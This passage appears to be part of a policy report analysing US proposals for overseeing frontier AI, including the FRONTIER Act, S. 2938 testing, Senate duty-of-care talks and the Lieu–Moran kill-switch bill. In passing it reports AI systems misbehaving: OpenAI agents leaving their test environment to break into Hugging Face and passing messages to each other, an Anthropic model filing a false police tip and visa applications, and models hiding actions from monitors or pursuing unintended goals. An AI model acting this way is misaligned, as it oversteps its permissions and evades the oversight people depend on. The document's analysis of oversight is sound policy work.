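| What happens on refusal | No announced penalty | Under the Defense Production Act, up to $10,000 or a year in prison for a willful refusal | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| How long it lasts | Until a company or the president loses interest | Until a president revokes it | Until the legislature repeals it or federal law displaces it |
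| Whether a court can enforce it | Probably not directly | Yes, if the act covers such reports | Yes |

The difference in who has to comply will grow if new developers enter the field. A startup that trains a frontier model next year would come under SB 53 automatically, but someone would have to persuade it to join the accord, and the least careful developers have the least reason to sign.

A court might still punish a company for breaking a voluntary commitment if the company deceived people about it. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving their customers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. If a signatory falsely advertised that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could have a case, and investors might too. These cases would depend on the false statement, so they would not apply to a company that openly abandoned the accord.

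SB 53 offers a stronger way to enforce the accord, because California can fine a signatory that writes its new controls into its published framework and then ignores them. A company can avoid that risk by keeping the controls in an internal document. The accord may therefore matter more under laws like California's than under federal law.

### Hawley wants certainty and Trahan wants openness

The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they are flexible. Trump and the companies reached the accord two weeks after Johnson announced the meeting, and they can revise it without a vote. This matters because a fixed compute threshold can become outdated within a few years. Trump also argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, which is partly true, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

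After signing, the accord's promises take about as long to take effect as a statute's duties. SB 53 applied 94 days after Governor Newsom signed it, and the accord's first deadline falls 93 days after its signing. But agreements save the months or years it takes to pass a bill, which in Congress is most of the delay.

There is also a good case for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helped someone plan a biological attack would be useful to the next attacker. Perhaps only intelligence agencies know which abilities a foreign government still lacks, and they can't share that with a private auditor. Developers may also let testers see more if their rivals won't read about it.

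Hawley's request is compatible with nearly all of the case for secrecy, because a statute can order tests and keep the results confidential, as SB 53 does with companies' assessments of internal use. He wants to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward," he told Roll Call. The testing center's record in 2026 supports him. It has lost two directors in a year and developers may refuse to deal with it, so it can't guarantee that it will test the next dangerous model.

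Trahan also wants safety work done where the public can see it, but the administration has moved the other way. In October it planned to have three senior officials from the testing center report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House, according to Reuters. The intelligence director chairs the main task force. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and money, ABC News reported. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

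The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison fits only some AI tests. A full account of a biology test, unlike a car's crash rating, might help someone build a weapon. A report on whether an AI agent stays within its instructions carries far less risk, and in 2025 CAISI published its findings on the security of DeepSeek's models. It could publish which models it tested, what it concluded and whether the company released the model anyway, while keeping dangerous methods secret. Without at least that information, voters and members of Congress have to take the administration's word that the testing is any good.

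## Bills that require disclosure, audits and incident reports

A disclosure law would make some of this information public whether or not the administration wanted it released. Each large developer would have to publish a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and an outside auditor would check whether the company followed it. The company would also have to report serious incidents to the government within days, but it wouldn't need permission to release a model. Securities law is similar in that a company may sell shares in a bad business as long as it tells investors the truth about it.

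The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal bill of this kind. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026, from Obernolte's office). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called their June draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but he thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

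### Duties that grow with the developer

The text before the US House sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI. Developers in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | None |
| Large | Publish and follow a risk framework; register every year; send Commerce a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its own models internally | An auditor checks once a year whether the company follows its framework |
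| Very large | Respond in writing to a verifier's findings | A verifier with a Commerce Department license judges, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

A large developer has to explain in its framework when it considers an ability dangerous, how it tests for that ability, how it decides whether to release a model or keep using it internally, and how it protects the weights. California's SB 53 has much the same requirements. The main addition is a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. SB 53 lets a developer write lax rules for itself, and a federal minimum could end that. But it isn't clear whether the under secretary could set a particular danger threshold or only require every framework to contain one.

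The developer must publish a report on each model, often called a model card, before or at release. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment under the company's framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but it must justify the redactions and send Commerce an unredacted copy. If it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it may postpone publication as long as Commerce has the report by the time of that release. Anthropic could have shared Mythos Preview with defenders on these terms, whereas the Romney group's 2024 bill might have delayed the program by 90 days.

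The smallest developers are exempt from more than the table shows. They don't need a framework, and the model card covers only assessments made under a framework. So a small developer that tested whether its model could help with weapons might not have to publish the result.

### Two kinds of audit

A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that followed a bad plan would get a good report. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to access all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the company may limit copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The company must publish a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

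The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the precautions are adequate. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with a 1 percent chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths would have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, or a $10 billion loss if each death counts as $10 million. It would pass if its expected benefits were worth $20 billion. A verifier who applied the standard literally wouldn't have to ask whether a cheap extra safeguard could have removed most of the risk.

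Companies would also choose their own verifiers, so a lenient verifier might attract more business. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against this, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to send their reports to Commerce and the company at the same time. Verifiers can lose their licenses if models they approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements.

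The bill weakens these incentives by protecting verifiers from lawsuits. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection seems necessary, because few organizations would accept unlimited liability for somebody else's model. But with this much protection, a careless verifier would have little to fear beyond losing its license.

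Verification would also start slowly. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until 28 December to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier on 1 April 2028, very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that autumn. By then the companies would have released several more generations of models. The duty to hire a verifier would never begin if no organization qualified for a license.

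### Incident reports and penalties

Frontier developers of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Incidents that occur during internal use would also count.

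SB 53 was already in force when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report it, since nobody was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI might have had to report by about the end of May, seven weeks before it began stopping the tests. By then, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other. OpenAI could have replied that the agents had not yet escaped its control, and the bill doesn't define loss of control.

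Disputes over which incidents companies must report can last for years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later the "critical" incidents that companies had to report still had no settled definition. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes this delay in a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation.

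Members of the public, including companies' own employees, could also report incidents to Commerce in confidence. But the July bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and SB 53 does too. Without that protection, Commerce would depend more heavily on companies to report themselves.

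The Commerce Department would receive the reports, but the Justice Department would enforce the duties in court. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a company that ignored its framework for 60 days could owe $60 million. A court could also order the company to comply.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and bring the same cases, but a federal suit would suspend any state suit over the same violations and prevent new ones while it lasted. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and block state suits for months or years.

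### A dangerous result before release

Suppose the law is fully in effect. On 1 March a very large developer tests a model it plans to release on 1 May. The model gives novices strong help with making a pathogen, and they couldn't get this help elsewhere.

Under the July bill, the company doesn't have to file an incident report about a frightening test result. The 72-hour rule applies only to incidents, and in this case nobody has stolen the weights, the model hasn't deceived its developer or escaped control, and no harm has happened yet.

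The company must follow its framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model without strong safeguards and the company releases it anyway, the Justice Department can ask a court to intervene. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons. It could loosen the threshold on 20 April, release the model on 1 May and publish its reasons on 20 May. If the under secretary's minimum requirements were specific enough, they would be the main obstacle to this.

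Commerce might learn of the result from the next quarterly summary. Rep. Trahan's office, in its description of the bill, refers to a general duty to report catastrophic risk from a company's models, "including internal use". The bill's text is narrower. It requires the under secretary to create a channel for such reports, but the only summaries a company must send concern risks from internal use. A developer could reasonably leave the result out on the grounds that its own staff are unlikely to make a pathogen.

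The verifier is therefore the most likely to tell the government. The company must hand over its test results when the verifier asks, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to volunteer them. If the verifier asks on 10 March and decides on 20 March that its last favorable finding no longer holds, it has until 27 March to inform Commerce and the company. State attorneys general who have opted in would also get the report. If the verifier thinks the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by 23 March. The public might learn nothing until the model card came out on 1 May, and the company could leave out of the card any details that would help an attacker.

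The under secretary could order a further assessment but not improvements to the company's safeguards. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the release, initially for up to 45 days, but only if the risk was imminent. Imminence would be fairly easy to argue with a release less than six weeks away.

The case would be harder if the company had postponed the release but kept the model on its servers. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a government lawyer could argue that the risk is present as soon as the model exists. The company's lawyer would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that the model exists.

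A developer classed only as large would have no verifier. Its auditor would check once a year, and only on whether the developer had followed its own framework, so Commerce might well not learn of the result until the day of the release.

### What Trahan's revision would change

On 19 November Trahan released a revised version that addresses several of these gaps. It would guarantee access for evaluators, extend incident reporting to near misses, let officials issue corrective orders and create an Office of AI Security. Hashim and colleagues say it would have a new Commerce Department regulator set up a system for evaluating advanced models. The revision also would not override stronger state laws. The text of H.R. 9925 is still the July version.

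Corrective orders would make the biggest difference in the pathogen case. An official who learned of the test result in March could order the company to add safeguards before the release, without first showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The company would have a specific instruction to follow, and the government would have an option between making a request and stopping the model altogether.

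Guaranteed access would make it harder for the company to keep the result from evaluators. The near-miss rule might not help. It would clearly apply if a tester had leaked the model's instructions and someone had deleted them in time, but it might not apply if the company had found a dangerous ability in an ordinary test, because the safety process would have worked as intended. A sentence requiring developers to report serious test results within a few days would remove the doubt.

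Reports of near misses would be valuable for other reasons. Anthropic's false police tip and its model's visa applications probably wouldn't count as critical safety incidents under the July bill, but officials could have learned from several reports of that kind that models were working around restrictions. The definition of a near miss would have to leave out trivial mistakes, or Commerce would get thousands of reports and miss the important ones.

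### The SAFE AI Act and two October proposals

On the same day as Trahan's revision, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, in publishing an outline of their SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

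Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Both stressed that states could adopt stronger protections. Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the wording and working with the committees that would handle the bill. According to Targeted News Service, they published a discussion draft on 2 December. A discussion draft is full legislative text that members have not yet introduced.

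Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft stronger and more comprehensive than earlier federal legislation, and call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI bills. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go beyond disclosure by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

In October, Senator Cantwell presented a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" risks from AI. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

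| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced bill |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Trahan's proposal, without Obernolte's formal support |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; the outline came first |
| Cantwell's framework | Policy framework |
| House proposal on lawsuits | Draft legislation |

Disclosure rules could strengthen lawsuits against AI developers. A family suing over an attack has to show that the developer was careless, and a published framework, a list of risk assessments and an auditor's report would give it much better evidence. The July FRONTIER Act requires companies to produce these documents, but only federal and state attorneys general can sue a developer for breaking its rules. Making it easier for victims to sue would let them use the documents too, but it could also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, because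 any clear promise might later help a plaintiff.

### Disclosure without the power to compel

In the pathogen case, the July bill would probably inform the government of the bad news but give officials little power to act on it short of an emergency. On 16 September, a group of advocacy organizations made a broader version of this complaint in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The groups argued that transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards, and they wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

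Events since SB 53 took effect give the objection some support, although a law can be useful without preventing every accident. OpenAI publicly announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the disclosure gave no official the power to delay the release. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face while California law required the company to publish and follow a framework that covered internal use.

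One reply is that other people act on what companies disclose. A bank may decide not to buy a risky model, and an insurer may charge more to cover its developer. Congress also reacts, as it did with the kill-switch bill after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI chose to publish its account of that incident. A reporting law would require companies to disclose future incidents, though most of the benefits of disclosure would still come after the harm.

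Disclosure requirements can make a company's promises legally binding. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has no announced penalty, whereas a company that broke its published framework under the FRONTIER Act could face daily fines and a court order. The value of such enforcement depends on what the framework promises, and therefore on the under secretary's minimum requirements. If those requirements were demanding, the bill would do more than require disclosure.

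That official would need money and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's capacity to keep up. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its under secretary would write the rules, license the verifiers and review every incident report from a developer, but the July text authorizes no funding for this work beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

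The objection holds for a law that requires only disclosure. It is less convincing against the July bill, because that bill sets minimum requirements, and weaker still against the November revision. If Congress kept the model cards but dropped the corrective orders, most of the objection would apply again.

### Whether large companies want rules that hurt their rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In AI policy, the usual accusation is that the leading developers welcome audits and paperwork because they can afford them and newer competitors can't.

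Compliance costs fall more heavily on smaller companies. If the framework, audit and reports cost $5 million a year, they would add 1.5 percent to the AI spending of the smallest "large" developer under the July bill, which spends about $333 million a year. They would add 0.15 percent for the smallest "very large" developer. The share is higher when measured against revenue, since a company that took in just over $50 million in three years averages about $17 million a year, and $5 million would be 30 percent of that.

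But a company in that position is funded by its investors, and adding 1.5 percent to its AI budget is unlikely to stop it from competing. Only the very large developers would have to pay for a licensed verifier, and a startup that has never trained a frontier model would have no duties. Large companies would still have an advantage, but the tiers make the bill a poor way to keep out new competitors.

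Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the audits in Anthropic's confidential draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine a developer periodically, and the developer could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the clock starts when the verifier decides that the risk is imminent, which could be weeks before the assessment ends.

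Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected "sensible" policies that the company had openly supported since June.

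Anthropic's draft looks more like an ordinary attempt by a company to limit what the government can do to it than an attempt to burden its rivals, since a stricter bill would have burdened them more. Weakening regulation in this way is also a form of capture, and probably the more serious danger for these bills, because a weak law could let members of Congress say that they had dealt with the problem. A rule that a company supports can still be useful. Anthropic and its competitors already publish detailed reports on their models, so they would give up little by accepting a duty to do so. Their position on corrective orders, which could delay a product, would be better evidence of how much regulation they are willing to accept.

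## Bills that let the government test, block or shut down a model

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials order a company to correct a model. Several other proposals go further, and the debate over them tends to treat three separate powers as one. If a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, officials with the power to test it could find this out. The power to refuse release would let them keep the model off the market until its developer added safeguards. The power to shut it down would let them stop the model after customers had started using it.

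A law can let the government test, block or shut down a model without granting all three powers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would require testing. In September 2026, Senate leaders negotiated over a power to block a model's release but published no text. The "kill switch" bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, H.R. 9917, deals with shutdown.

| | Testing (S. 2938) | Refusing release (Senate talks) | Shutdown (H.R. 9917) |
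|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company develops a model above 10^26 operations | Officials judge a model unsafe | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Who decides | The energy secretary | Not settled | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Proof needed | None | Not settled | A finding that the incident occurred |
| Appeal | None in the bill | Federal court | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |

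It makes sense to demand much stronger proof for a shutdown than for a test, because a needless shutdown could cut thousands of businesses off from the model, whereas a test would only waste some time.

### What S. 2938 would require

A bill before the US Senate would give the energy secretary 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", the bill's broad term for harms such as weaponization and loss of control. Testers would have to try jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its model.

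Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over what the department needs, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and details of how the company trained it. With the weights, testers could remove the safeguards and see what a thief could do with the model. But the bill doesn't explain how the department must protect the weights or what else the government may do with them. The department guards nuclear secrets, so it is probably better at this than most agencies, but every extra copy gives thieves another target. Testers could avoid making a copy by working on the developer's computers, which the bill's wording seems to allow.

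No one could deploy a model, which includes selling access to it or publishing its weights, without complying with these duties. The ban does not depend on the test results. A company that complied could release its model even if testers found that it gave novices strong help with a pathogen. Releasing a harmless model would be illegal if the company had refused to hand over its training data. S. 2938 is therefore not a licensing bill, but it could become something close to one, because the department might argue that taking part means waiting until the tests are over, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing them.

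The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, and a developer that refused to cooperate would owe it even if it released nothing. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, which is about 7 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 73 percent for one that takes in $500 million. The bill has no appeal clause, so a company would have to rely on the general law that lets courts review agency actions.

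Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. If the program started as late as the bill allows, the department would have only 270 days of experience to draw on. The program must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", but Congress would have to pass another law to carry one out.

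The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new money. It also called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The label is fair, since a company that must hand over its weights or pay a daily fine would feel regulated. The prediction is too confident. The bill, S. 2938, has been before Senator Cruz's Commerce Committee since September 2025 and lacks the 60 Senate votes that a licensing law would also need.

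### The bill to put CAISI into law

In June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the CAISI bill, H.R. 9363. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let developers make voluntary agreements with the center to test their models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it gives the center's director no power to write or enforce rules. The center could also assess Chinese models, and publishing its findings would be optional. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

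One clause would make it harder to use any power to block models that Congress later created. It would bar federal and state governments from regulating a company's related activities using information that the company gave the center. If a developer gave the center test logs showing that its model could help with a pathogen, the Commerce Department couldn't cite those logs in an order to hold the model back. Lawyers could argue about whether the clause also covers results that the center produced itself.

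The clause is reasonable for a voluntary program, because companies will show testers more if the testers can't use the information against them. But a law that let the government block models would have to change the clause. Otherwise the officials who knew most about a model would have to withhold their evidence from the officials deciding whether to block it.

The committee text also lets the center hire up to 15 technical experts at special pay rates as high as the vice president's salary. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that cap but withdrew it because, Roll Call reported, the right number was not yet clear.

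### The Senate's duty of care

After the Anthropic researchers' warnings in September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Cruz and Senator Klobuchar worked on a bill that would have gone beyond testing. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters on 11 September that the bill would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

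Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

In negligence law, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A duty of care based on this test would require a company to buy a safeguard that prevented more damage than it cost, even if the most the company could owe in court was too little to make the purchase pay off. A company would also breach this duty by omitting a cheap precaution, an omission the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might overlook.

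The negotiators hadn't settled the extent of the government's power. Its effect would depend heavily on who had to go to court first. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a release, the company could sell the model in the meantime. If the company had to sue, the model would stay off the market while the judge decided, and a few months' delay could make it obsolete even if the company won.

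The senators also described different dangers. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test for cyberattacks as well. A law limited to Cruz's two examples would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

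By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Semafor that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Other senators had tried to bypass the negotiations. The Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a kill switch bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). On the 29th, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI risk management bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

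### The Lieu–Moran kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 House bill, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have 90 days to write the rules.

The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at current US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the bill uses current prices, a model could lose coverage if computing became cheaper. For example, if a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a model that took 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million to train and would be covered. If the rental price fell by half,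 the cost would drop to about $69 million and the same model would no longer be covered. CISA could correct this by lowering the threshold, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions every year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't limit it to raising the thresholds.

The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

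- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the second requires harm. A model that hid one trivial action from its monitor would have caused a covered incident, but a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not have, if it behaved as intended and nobody had died. The bill therefore addresses loss of control but does very little about misuse until after an attack.

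An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could be as mild as suspending one account. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would verify. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

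OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reasonably argue that this exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle, since the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model meets neither condition, so Congress would have to drop both to cover models in internal use.

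### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on Monday. On Friday, a government tester finds that the model gives novices strong help with a pathogen, but people have already downloaded 40,000 copies.

A power to refuse release would have helped only if officials had used it before Monday. S. 2938 would have required the company to take part in testing before release, but the company could still have published the weights whatever the tests found. Because anyone can download the model, CAISI could examine it under H.R. 9363 without the company's help and warn other agencies. A warning might lead companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly, which would be useful, but people could still download the model.

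H.R. 9917 would do less, because no covered incident has occurred and the company might not qualify anyway. The bill applies to those who offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. Cloud companies that run the model for customers could qualify, but only if each earned enough from it. If 20 of them each earned $40 million, the bill would cover none of them, despite their combined revenue of $800 million. CISA could widen the definitions to include them, but it couldn't add a way to shut down a copy on someone's home computer. Lieu seemed to accept this limit in August, when he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

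In May, Steve Bannon and other Trump allies signed a letter comparing AI with nuclear systems and aviation. The comparison supports checks before release, but it is a much weaker argument for shutdowns. A regulator can ground every plane of a certain type because airlines know where their planes are, but nobody knows where all the copies of a downloaded model are.

Open-weight models are probably the best argument for letting officials refuse a release. A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall published weights, so it would be reasonable to demand better evidence of safety before publication. The power would still not apply to developers in China, and it would deprive American researchers and small companies of some models they would have used safely.

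### A shutdown order and 300 hospitals

Suppose 300 hospitals use a hosted model to read scans and check prescriptions. The same model, working at a bank, hides several transfers from the software that monitors it. This is a covered incident, and the homeland security secretary orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere.

Hospitals that had let their old systems lapse would work more slowly and make more mistakes. If the shutdown caused one extra death in the first week at every tenth hospital, 30 people would die, three times the death threshold for a covered incident. The secretary would have to decide without knowing whether the bank's model would have gone on to do something much worse.

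The bill requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. CISA must also consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary could also suspend the bank's account without cutting off the hospitals. But the requirement to consider critical infrastructure applies to the rules and not to emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, and the text doesn't expressly require the secretary to weigh the effects of the shutdown itself.

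The hospitals also could not petition, because only the company would have that right. The company would have to tell users about the order "to the extent practicable", but this could happen after the model had stopped. If the company petitioned at the last permitted moment and the secretary took the full five days, a week would pass before any answer.

Congress could improve the bill by requiring the secretary to weigh the harm from a shutdown and to exempt users whose lives or safety depend on the model, unless the danger comes from their own systems. It could also require hospitals to keep a working backup, which they should have anyway in case the developer has an outage. An earlier version of the same model would be convenient but might have the same fault.

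### Delay and government expertise

Opponents of these powers argue that government reviews would be slow and that officials don't know enough to judge a frontier model. The two problems are connected, because an office with too few experts has to review models either slowly or superficially.

None of the bills deals with this convincingly. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department a large new task but no money to do it. H.R. 9363 would double CAISI's current funding, but its own sponsor considers the amount inadequate. H.R. 9917 gives CISA 90 days to write binding rules on shutdown but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down, so companies would have to meet the requirement before they had the guidance.

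Supporters can reply that the government doesn't need to understand a model better than its developer does. It needs to know about weapons, and the national laboratories hold classified knowledge of them that company staff mostly can't see. This argument works well for nuclear and biological tests. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because companies and a few nonprofits such as METR have most of the expertise.

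A fixed deadline for officials to object, such as 30 days, would limit the delay and let a company know the longest it could have to wait. But an overworked office would let some models through untested, so it would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

### Free speech, due process and political abuse

A company might claim that an order not to release a model violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. The claim would be strongest for a researcher who wanted to publish a model's weights. Even so, weights are less clearly a way to exchange ideas than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that no one can read. The claim would be weaker against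 an order to shut down a model that had broken into a bank's computers, because the order would be a response to the break-in rather than to speech. Courts haven't ruled on powers like these, so the outcome is uncertain.

The due-process objection to H.R. 9917 is that the secretary can shut down a model before hearing from the company. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to act first in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine immediately, partly because the operator could get a prompt decision afterward. That law also gave officials five days to answer a request for relief. But its inspectors had to find an imminent danger, whereas H.R. 9917 requires only an incident that has already happened. Requiring a continuing danger would make the bill easier to defend in court and stop the secretary from shutting down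 a model over a fault that the company had fixed.

Some conservatives see a more basic threat. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles 2026) warned in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim". That is an overstatement, because the secretary would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order before judges. But the warning has some force because the bill defines an incident broadly. Frontier models have hidden their actions or pursued goals nobody intended often enough that a secretary who wanted to punish a company for annoying the president might well find something that qualified. Limiting full shutdowns to cases of serious harm, or a serious and continuing risk of it, would make such abuse much harder.

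Even without the bill, the government has some power over models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

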